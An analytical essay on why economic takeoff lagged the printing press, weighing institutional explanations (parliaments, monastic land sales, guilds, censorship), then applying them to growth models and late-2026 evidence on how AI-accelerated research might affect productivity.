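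Even if the Revolution transformed public borrowing, its effect on industry is uncertain. The new loans paid for a war with France. North and Weingast argue that private borrowers benefited too, because the trade in government debt created banks and securities that businesses could use. But they have almost no data on private interest rates before 1688, and they acknowledge that they cannot perform a major test of their thesis. Early textile mills also needed little capital, so cheaper credit would have mattered less to them than to canal builders.

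The timing is a more serious problem. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of English productivity growth to about 1600, almost a century before the Revolution. That date is uncertain, but output per person was rising by the 1650s, and workers had begun leaving farming decades earlier. So the Revolution almost certainly did not start English growth, though it could have sped it up later. Their model could not detect a later acceleration because it allows average productivity growth to change only once between 1550 and 1800.

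### Atlantic merchants and weak kings

In *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) offer an explanation that begins earlier. After 1500, trade with the Americas, Africa and Asia, including the slave trade, made some Europeans very rich. The profits were too small to transform whole economies directly. But where kings were already fairly weak, the money went to independent merchants, who used it to demand further limits on royal power. Where kings were strong, they and their allies kept most of the profits.

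Portugal's Crown had a monopoly on spices from the East Indies, and Spain's controlled colonial trade through an office in Seville. In England, Parliament blocked many royal attempts to create monopolies, so individuals and small partnerships did most of the trading. Dutch merchants helped pay for the revolt against Spanish rule. Holland's spending on the war rose from 960,000 guilders in 1579 to 5 million in 1599.

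To test the argument, Acemoglu and colleagues score the limits on each country's ruler from 1 (none) to 7. They then ask whether the effect of Atlantic trade on income between 1500 and 1820 depended on a country's average score for 1400 and 1500. For the five main trading countries (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain), their estimates imply:

percentage change in income per person for 1 percent more Atlantic voyages = −0.068 + 0.14 × (score − 1)

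A doubling of voyages is associated with about 5 percent lower income in countries with a score of 1, about 5 percent higher income in those with a score of 2, and about 16 percent higher income in those with a score of 3. Trade therefore seems to have helped only countries whose rulers already faced some limits.

This result depends heavily on the scores, which Acemoglu and colleagues assigned mainly from a historical encyclopedia. They call the income figures, which come from Angus Maddison, "no more than educated guesses".

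### English and Iberian parliaments

In *Comparative European institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385-1800*, Henriques and Palma (2021) check whether Spain and Portugal had worse institutions than England in 1500. They count the years in which each country's parliament met. For Spain they use the Cortes of Castile, the kingdom with about three-quarters of the population.

| Period | England | Castile | Portugal |
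|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1549 | 20 | 22 | 4 |
| 1550–1599 | 21 | 35 | 4 |
| 1600–1649 | 24 | 38 | 5 |
| 1650–1699 | 29 | 11 | 7 |
| 1700–1749 | 48 | 5 | 0 |

A parliament that meets often may only be approving the king's taxes, so Henriques and Palma also record why each parliament met. Between 1385 and 1700, rulers asked for extraordinary taxes in 64 percent of the years in which England's Parliament met, compared with 51 percent in Castile. Other measures favour Spain and Portugal before 1600. Their rulers debased the coinage less than England's did, and both countries had credible systems of public debt about two centuries before England. In England, Henry VII declared some of his richest subjects traitors and seized their estates.

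Henriques and Palma conclude that English institutions pulled ahead only around the Civil War of the 1640s. When they correct the scores that Acemoglu and colleagues gave each country, the earlier results no longer hold. Their findings seriously weaken the claim that England entered the Atlantic trade with better institutions than Spain, although parliaments met much less often in Portugal than in either country.

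The new date fits the rise in English output per person after 1650 and Broadberry and Zhai's estimate that productivity began to grow in the 1640s. It does not fit the 1600 date for the start of growth. If that date is right, growth began under kings who forced their subjects to lend them money.

Henriques and Palma also argue that growth in Spain and Portugal faded after their parliaments weakened, but their own growth rates fit this argument poorly. Those rates imply that Spanish output per person fell by about a fifth between 1550 and 1600, even though the Cortes met in 35 of the 50 years. Portuguese output per person rose by roughly a third between 1700 and 1750, when parliament never met. The decline of parliaments may have hurt both countries in the long run, but something else determined when they grew.

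### The sale of monastic land

Land was the main form of wealth in sixteenth-century England, but monasteries owned about a third of it and could not legally sell. In the Dissolution, which began in 1535, Henry VIII confiscated their property, and the Crown quickly sold most of it. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, find that the places affected went on to have more productive farms and more industry.

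Buyers of monastic land had an advantage over other landowners. Many English tenants held their farms by perpetual copyhold, which fixed the rent in money for them and their heirs forever. They had won these terms after the Black Death, when labour was scarce. Monasteries were powerful enough to insist on shorter leases, so perpetual copyhold was 70 percent less common on monastic land.

Heldring and colleagues explain how perpetual copyhold, despite its apparent security, could discourage improvement. A tenant who drains a field loses the benefit by leaving for a better job in town. Some tenants therefore stay on the farm when they would be more productive elsewhere, and others invest less in case they leave. A skilled farmer gains little by buying the land, because the rent it brings in stays fixed however much the harvest improves.

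A survey that Henry ordered before the confiscation lists every manor the monasteries owned. Heldring and colleagues use it to compare parishes where monasteries had owned land with others in the same county, adjusting for parish size and for tax payments in 1525.

| Outcome | Difference in monastic parishes | Average parish |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the gentry, 1700 | 0.2 more | 0.7 |
| Men working in farming, 1831 | 3 percentage points lower | 62 percent |
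| Land enclosed by Parliament, 1750–1840 | 8 percentage points more likely | 37 percent |
| At least one textile mill, 1838 | 1 percentage point more likely | 4 percent |

Many of the gentry, who were landowners below the nobility, farmed for profit. Enclosure turned shared land into private property. Former monastic parishes had higher wheat yields and more threshing machines.

Monasteries might have owned the land with the best prospects. To check this, Heldring and colleagues compare how parishes changed between the late Middle Ages and the Industrial Revolution, and get similar results for the gentry, occupations and mills. Monastic and other parishes also grew at about the same pace before 1535, according to tax records. But other changes could have affected the monastic parishes in the three centuries between the sale and the opening of the mills. For example, these parishes had fewer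 Catholics, and the law discriminated against Catholic landowners.

The direct effect was small. About a third of parishes had contained monastic land, so a difference of 3 percentage points in those parishes lowers the national share of men in farming by about 1 point, while the share of English workers in farming fell by 26 points between 1500 and 1800. Comparing parishes would miss any benefit that spread across the country, such as a more active national land market or workers moving to distant towns. Heldring and colleagues also say they cannot test whether commercial farming caused the Industrial Revolution.

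Even so, the sale happened about 65 years before productivity began to rise, which makes it a better candidate than the Glorious Revolution for helping to start English growth. It also complicates the case for secure property, because Henry took a third of the country's land from its owners, which limits on rulers are supposed to prevent, and farming seems to have improved as a result. Letting land reach people who could use it well may have mattered more than protecting existing owners.

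### Guilds and apprentices

Guilds, the associations of masters that controlled many urban trades, decided who could practise a craft. Historians disagree about whether they helped or hindered new techniques.

De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, argue that guilds helped spread knowledge. Most craft skill was tacit, meaning that people learned it by working beside someone who had it. Somebody had to enforce apprenticeship agreements, because parents could not specify everything a master should teach their son, and the master could take their fee and withhold some of the training.

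In their model, the enforcer determines whom a young person can learn from. With no enforcement, children learn only from their parents. In a clan, or extended family, trust among relatives lets them learn from uncles and cousins as well. A guild can enforce agreements between strangers, but it limits the number of apprentices to keep prices high. In a market, the state enforces contracts and prevents such restrictions.

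Learning from strangers helps because they know different things. Suppose masters' skills range evenly from 0 to 100 and a young worker adopts the best method he sees. His expected skill is 50 after seeing one master and 80 after seeing four unrelated masters. If the four belong to one clan and learned the same methods from the same elders, it is still 50. Some European guilds encouraged learning from strangers by having young craftsmen work for several masters as journeymen.

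De la Croix and colleagues think China, India and the Middle East relied on clans, while Europe moved from families to guilds and later to markets. They build on work by Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, who contrast Chinese clans with European "corporations", formal organisations that do not depend on family ties. European masters and apprentices were less likely to be related than those elsewhere, which fits their model. They argue that Europe changed because its small families spread knowledge so poorly that people had more to gain from an alternative, while clans worked well enough to make the change less attractive.

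Sheilagh Ogilvie and colleagues report that guilds, merchant associations and local communities in Württemberg closely regulated trade and employment until after 1850. These restrictions impeded trade and delayed industry. Guilds controlled crafts in Wildberg and Auingen until 1862, and small factories then appeared in the surrounding districts. Railways arrived in the same period, so the end of guild control was probably not the only reason the factories appeared.

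These findings are compatible because they compare guilds with different alternatives. A guild can spread skills better than a clan and still do worse than an open market. Guilds had existed since the Middle Ages, so they cannot explain why productivity began to rise around 1600. A gradual escape from their restrictions, such as the clothmakers' move to the countryside, could help explain the rise.

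### Patents and banned books

A patent lets an inventor keep some of the profit from an invention, so a lack of patents could have discouraged people from developing new techniques. But English farmers had become much more productive by 1700, when agricultural patents were still rare. Heldring and colleagues found 388 agricultural patents between 1672 and 1850, and inventors filed 95 percent of them after 1780. Farmers may not have needed patents because they could profit from a better crop rotation even if their neighbours copied it.

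Censorship is a better explanation for slow growth in a particular country than for a lag across all of Europe, because a ban often moved printing across a border without ending it. Eighteenth-century French readers relied heavily on foreign publishers for the many books their government prohibited, according to research that Ogilvie and colleagues cite. Around 1700, Dutch publishers produced half of Europe's books. Smuggled books presumably cost more and reached fewer people, so censorship could still have slowed a country's growth by keeping useful knowledge from people who would have applied it.

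### Similar knowledge under different rules

If good institutions were all that knowledge needed to produce a growth takeoff, educated places that had them should have taken off. Württemberg fits this idea because it had knowledge without open markets. It had about 400 parish schools by 1600 and made schooling compulsory in 1649, yet 15 of the 24 German states with figures for 1849 were richer.

But Württemberg also had an unusually strong parliament, so limiting a ruler's power is not enough to open markets. Poland's kings also faced tight limits, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, but these limits mainly protected nobles and did little for merchants. A parliament defends the people it represents, who may prefer a monopoly to competition.

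The Dutch Republic is a harder case for the institutional argument. It printed more books per head than any other country in Europe, merchants dominated its government, and interest rates fell to about a third of their earlier level after the revolt. In the 1680s it could borrow £5 million at 4 percent, while the English Crown paid between 6 and 30 percent for small loans. Yet Dutch growth stalled after 1600, so knowledge and good institutions together did not produce a takeoff there. Wars and trade barriers hurt the Dutch, who also lacked Britain's coal.

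England had fewer books per head than the Netherlands, and its government became a reliable borrower later. England's advantages over both places included coal, skilled mechanics and a large home market. The comparison suggests that restrictive rules could prevent growth, but removing them was not enough to produce a takeoff.

### Whether printing changed the rules

Institutions would not be a separate condition if printing and literacy had produced them. Readers might have demanded better government, for example, or merchants who learned bookkeeping from printed manuals might have grown rich enough to limit their kings' power.

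In an early version of their study of eight countries, Baten and van Zanden find a correlation of 0.56 between books per head and limits on the ruler's power to seize capital, so the two measures share about a third of their variation. Each still predicts faster wage growth when the other is in the same regression. Books and institutions therefore seem to have had partly separate effects, though the sample is too small to distinguish them precisely. The correlation does not show which came first, but the Dutch could print so much partly because their government allowed it.

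Printing probably contributed to some changes in the rules. Reformers used it to spread their ideas, and without the Reformation Henry VIII might not have closed the monasteries. But sixteenth-century England produced few books per head, about as few as Spain, where monasteries kept their land.

Württemberg is the best evidence that literacy did not automatically improve institutions. Despite widespread literacy there, the guilds kept their legal powers well into the nineteenth century.

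## What the lag implies for AI that speeds up knowledge production

AI could face obstacles like Württemberg's guilds, but it could also remove some of the obstacles that held Europe back. It should shorten delays caused by missing knowledge and scarce expertise, though it will do much less to shorten the time it takes to build things, run physical experiments or change laws.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts treated AI as a possible new method of invention, and Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, takes the same view. On this view, AI is more like the printing press or the scientific societies than the spinning jenny, because it could lead to better machines, drugs and batteries rather than just making one product, such as yarn, cheaper.

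### Which delays shrink

A technology that starts at one-tenth of the productivity it needs takes 231 years to come into use if it improves by 1 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, it takes about 24. But suppose people then need another 20 years to pass laws and build factories, however fast knowledge is growing. If g is the yearly rate of improvement, the whole delay is:

years of delay = ln(10) ÷ ln(1 + g) + 20

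| Yearly improvement | Years to reach the threshold | Years of lawmaking and building | Total | Share of the total spent on lawmaking and building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 231 | 20 | 251 | 8% |
| 10% | 24 | 20 | 44 | 45% |
| 100% | 3 | 20 | 23 | 86% |

If knowledge grows a hundred times faster, the delay becomes only about eleven times shorter. Lawmaking and building hardly matter in the first row but account for most of the delay in the last. They could therefore be the main cause of a lag after AI speeds up knowledge production, even though historians can safely ignore them when explaining the lag after 1450.

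The 20-year delay is only an example. It could be shorter if a government speeds up building permits or AI helps engineers design factories. It could also be longer, because a company that expects much better technology next year has a reason to wait.

### AI systems as a population of researchers

Population growth is unlikely to absorb the gains from AI. With land as unimportant as it had become by 1860, population growth as rapid as industrialising England's would cancel only about 0.3 percent a year of productivity growth. If AI raised productivity by 3 percent a year, the same population growth would offset about a tenth of the gain. Families in industrial countries have also become smaller as incomes have risen.

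The number of AI systems could grow much faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares improvements in AI efficiency to population growth, because they let the same chips run more automated researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems match human experts at today's running costs. If AI did all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would increase this workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

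More researchers speed up progress only if new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses an equation much like the one in Jones's model of the Industrial Revolution:

yearly improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the quality of AI software (A) also doubles the amount of research labour (E). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much additional researchers contribute and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Progress therefore speeds up if λ ÷ β is greater than 1.

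Jones's historical values are 0.75 for λ and 0.5 for β, a ratio of 1.5. At that ratio, software that had become 16 times better would be improving twice as fast as at the start. If β were 1, the ratio would be 0.75, and the same software would be improving half as fast as at the start.

Jones's preindustrial economy needed a ratio of only one-third, because doubling its technology could eventually support eight times as many people. But the population took centuries to grow that much, while a company can run extra copies of a more efficient AI system immediately.

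Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the ratio in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed that high and nothing else slowed research down, AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited data. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone could not produce this acceleration. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for such an acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

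### Access to knowledge and skilled people

AI can make knowledge easier to access than printing did. Readers of a printed manual had to find it, pay for it and understand its language. An AI system can find the relevant passage, translate it and answer questions about it. Japan's government had to produce a vast technical literature before its industries could absorb Western methods. An engineer with AI could now get a translation in seconds, so delays of this kind should be much shorter.

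But AI cannot pass on knowledge that nobody has recorded, and companies still guard valuable methods, as Boulton and Watt did. People also have to use what is available. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. The product's design had caused the delay, not the models' abilities, and the company could remove it quickly.

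AI may change the supply of skilled labor even more. Britain had to train its mechanics one at a time, and steady work for professional engineers took decades to develop. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Like printing, AI gives people access to expertise, but it can also do part of an expert's work. If a shortage of highly skilled people was a major cause of the historical lag, AI should raise output much sooner than printing did.

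This argument is strongest for work done on a computer. Watt's condenser needed an accurately bored cylinder as well as a good idea, and AI without robots cannot bore cylinders. A country with unlimited engineering advice could still be short of electricians and machinists.

### Physical work and institutions

Chan and colleagues point out that a company can start using better AI software almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Similarly, AI could help scientists design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to each patient.

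New knowledge can eventually speed up physical work too, as it did when planing machines made metalworking faster. But someone had to build those machines first, so slow physical work can delay the improvements that would speed it up.

Institutions may be even slower to change, because changing them requires agreement among people who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They distinguish four stages between an AI advance and its effect on society: developers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. An AI system that improves its own design directly speeds up only the first stage.

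Governments can sometimes change the rules quickly. Henry VIII did so when he seized the monasteries' land, but any effect on national productivity took decades to appear.

People can also avoid old institutions instead of reforming them. English clothmakers escaped urban guilds by moving to the countryside, and new companies built around AI could similarly grow without waiting for established ones to reorganise. But they could not bypass existing institutions where the law requires a licensed doctor or a human judge.

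### How bottlenecks limit output

Economists model this problem by treating the economy as a set of many tasks, all of them essential. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, even an unlimited amount of some tasks cannot produce unlimited output.

At an elasticity of one half, the mathematics is simple. Let s be the initial weight of the tasks that AI takes over, which is also their share of costs. X is the amount of those tasks, Z is the amount of all other tasks, and both start at 1. Total output, Y, is then given by:

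1 ÷ Y = s ÷ X + (1 − s) ÷ Z

As X grows without limit, s ÷ X approaches zero and output approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s). If s is 0.1, that limit is 1.11 times the original output. A tenfold increase in X already raises output to 1.10 times its original level, so further increases add very little. Similarly, if a machine eliminates a one-hour step from a ten-hour job, the job still takes nine hours, however fast the machine is. Workers can then finish 11 percent more jobs in the same time.

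Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the formula for any elasticity below 1:

output compared with before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes when AI performs some tasks in unlimited amounts.

| Tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of the US economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
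| Tasks with 10% of costs | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| All cognitive work, about a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Tasks with 90% of costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, based mainly on research into how easily capital can replace labour. They also cite the share of US private business income that goes to the owners of computers, which has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. The fall is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it does not show whether 0.3 is a better estimate than 0.6.

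The formula leaves out what workers do after AI takes over their tasks. If people do all the work at first and then move to the remaining tasks, the exponent rises from σ ÷ (1 − σ) to 1 ÷ (1 − σ). With an elasticity of one half, automating a third of the work would then raise output by 125 percent instead of 50 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability* applies the same reasoning to AI research. If AI could do 90 percent of research tasks in unlimited amounts and human researchers moved to the rest, those remaining tasks would still limit research output, but the limit could be as high as 100 times the original level.

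### Ideas that help with every task

The formula also understates what AI could do through research, because new ideas can raise productivity in tasks that AI cannot perform. A better battery helps a builder who uses a cordless drill, and a better drug lets a nurse care for more patients. If new ideas make every task 1 percent more productive, total output rises by 1 percent whatever the elasticity. If this happened every year, the gain would pass 11 percent after 11 years and keep growing.

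Clark's calculation for printing similarly left out the gains from applying what people read. Measuring AI only by the size of the software industry would repeat this mistake.

But research has bottlenecks too. If physical experiments account for half the cost of research and cannot go any faster, and the elasticity of substitution between experiments and thinking is one half, unlimited thinking by AI would only double the amount of research. Research that used to raise productivity by 1 percent a year might then raise it by 2 percent. Over 35 years, output would double instead of rising by 42 percent, which is a great improvement but not explosive growth.

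### The case for slow effects

Jones and Tonetti include both effects in a larger model, in which ideas improve machines and people and also increase automation. They base it on US history since 1950, a period in which machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most growth came from using these machines for more and more tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth through 2023.

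*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) projects that if AI continues this pattern, growth in income per person will rise from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 would be 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Machines take over more tasks each year, but people still perform some essential ones and improve slowly. The paper concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these "weak links", which delays the largest gains.

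The historical estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each task machines had performed in different years. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also relied on introspection to choose the future improvement rate for human work, 0.5 percent a year, though this rate is consistent with the low historical figures.

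Even in the central version of the slow scenario, where the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, though this takes a very long time.

Other economists have forecast the next decade without modelling this feedback. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect it to add 0.7 points. Over ten years, that would raise productivity by less than 1 percent and about 7 percent, respectively.

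Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about speed from studying how people adopt technology. They expect economic effects to be gradual even if AI abilities keep improving rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects transformative effects to unfold over decades.

Software engineering is a useful test because AI is especially good at it and companies have adopted AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI replaces a profession once its abilities pass some threshold. The example is a serious problem for forecasts of sudden mass replacement, but less so for forecasts of faster growth, because engineers who keep their jobs could still produce much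 more.

### The case for fast effects

*GATE* (2025), a model from the AI research group Epoch AI, starts with investment in computing power. More computing power lets AI perform more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. While automation is under way, the world economy in the model grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3 percent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year.

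Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model's default version can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. They then assume that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are uncertain about AI's potential, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

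These growth rates are consistent with the bottleneck formula, which limits how much output can rise, not how quickly. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. In a simple economy where people do all the work at first and then move to the tasks that remain, automating 30 percent of tasks could raise output about 2.5-fold, or about 20 percent a year if it took five years. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise about 1.7-fold, or 11 percent a year over five years but only 1 percent a year over fifty. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as the strength of the bottlenecks.

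Potlogea and Ho think automation could be fast because the supply of AI labour is much easier to increase than that of human labour. A country needs about two decades to raise and educate a new worker, but it can build a data centre in much less time. AI has this advantage in supplying workers of all kinds, not only scarce experts.

GATE's weakest assumption is that AI can replace people in every task without additional equipment such as robots. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also acknowledges that the model does not fully represent regulation, electricity supply or the capacity to make advanced chips. On the other hand, the model leaves out productivity growth from other technologies, which would make output grow faster.

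Some of the model's numbers are clearly wrong. Potlogea and Ho call its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model's recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Investors may have been much too cautious, but they may also have known about costs that the model leaves out. In a review that Epoch AI published, Ben Golub calls some of the model's assumptions controversial but values it as "a starting point to argue about", which is a fair way to use it.

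In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where advances in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth accelerates so quickly that output becomes infinite within six years. Output cannot become infinite in a real economy, so the result means only that nothing in the model stops the acceleration.

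*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Davidson and colleagues' work with Jones and Tonetti's. Both include bottlenecks, but Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's results support this. When they assume that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI will remove bottlenecks, and less about how bottlenecks work.

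### Replacing labour as coal replaced land

Another argument for fast growth is that England's growth accelerated partly because coal reduced its need for scarce land. Labour is now the scarce input, because companies can build more machines but cannot quickly create more workers. If AI replaced labour as coal replaced land, growth could accelerate again, perhaps much more sharply.

When production needs workers, each additional machine adds less than the one before because fewer people are available to operate it. If machines could do everything, including making more machines, this limit would disappear, and output would grow at the following rate:

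growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

An economy that invests 20 percent of its output, produces 40 cents a year for each dollar of capital and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year grows at 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. If its capital became twice as productive, growth would rise to 11 percent. If it also invested 40 percent of its output, growth would rise to 27 percent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) likewise finds that fully automating production would have dramatic effects, even without automated research.

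AI would raise growth less if it replaced people only partially. RAND, a research organisation, estimates that annual growth would be 3.8 percentage points higher on average if AI could replace people completely than if it only assisted them. The median difference is 2.6 points, lower than the average because some simulations produce very fast growth. RAND treats these figures as an upper bound, since they assume that safe and fully autonomous AI exists and that people deploy it successfully.

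The comparison with land has limits, because coal replaced land in a few large uses, mainly heat and power, while people do an enormous variety of work. Kishtainy observes that machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before they could take over the whole economy. AI also depends on labour, because people build its data centres, chip factories and power stations. For the workforce to stop limiting growth, AI would have to do most of the economy's work and take few workers to produce.

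Even if labour does become less important, wages could lag behind output, as English rents did after 1760. Output per person could then take off without a similar takeoff in pay.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI was speeding up some kinds of knowledge production by late 2026. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI also wrote most of the code at leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

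These achievements are in mathematics and software, where researchers can often test ideas without waiting for anyone to build anything physical. They are strong evidence that knowledge can now grow faster, but only weak evidence that the rest of the economy will grow faster too.

US productivity figures had improved, though not dramatically. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), and in December it raised the figure to 2.4 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It also raised its estimate for the third quarter alone from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that quarterly figures are volatile, and growth in the previous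 quarter was only 2.1 percent.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Growth since 2019 has been much faster than in the previous twelve years but close to the long-run average. Some of the improvement came before AI could do much work on its own, so AI cannot explain all of it. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent in the latest year. The economist Alex Imas nevertheless thinks AI's effects have begun to appear in the national figures. He at first reported no such effect in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he updates as new studies appear, but he changed his assessment in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data.

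Output per hour is also an imperfect measure of what AI contributes through knowledge, because it rises when companies give workers more equipment, even if nobody has discovered anything.

Workers' share of output should fall if AI is replacing labour, but one quarter's figure is not enough to tell whether that was happening. The share fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations also rose by 18.7 percent over the year, so the share may have fallen because companies kept more of what they earned.

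A single year of data cannot settle the dispute between the fast and slow views. The difference between 2.4 percent and the long-run average is 0.2 percentage points, less than the 0.3 points by which the agency had just revised its estimate. Even perfect data would leave a problem, because productivity growth varies for many reasons besides AI. If it typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, the time needed to detect a lasting change is roughly:

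years needed = (2 × 1.5 ÷ change in growth)²

A change in growth is detectable once it is twice as large as the uncertainty in the average growth rate. The increase of 0.7 percentage points that Aghion and Bunel forecast would take about 18 years to detect, and Acemoglu's forecast of 0.1 points would take 900. An increase of 10 points would be detectable within a year.

A few years of ordinary growth therefore could not confirm the slow view, although fast growth could quickly confirm the fast one. According to research by Crafts that Kishtainy cites, steam power's gains came only after 1830, more than half a century after Boulton and Watt's first commercial engines. Before then, the industries that used steam were too small to affect the whole economy. Computers raised productivity sooner than steam had, and AI may be faster still, but even a ten-year delay would extend well beyond 2026.

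Waiting longer might not reveal AI's eventual effect on growth, either. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, an economy in which AI eventually does every task looks almost the same for 75 years as one in which 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth eventually explodes in the first economy and slows to 0.5 percent a year in the second. Data on which tasks still need people, and how quickly that list is shrinking, would distinguish the two sooner than data on national output.
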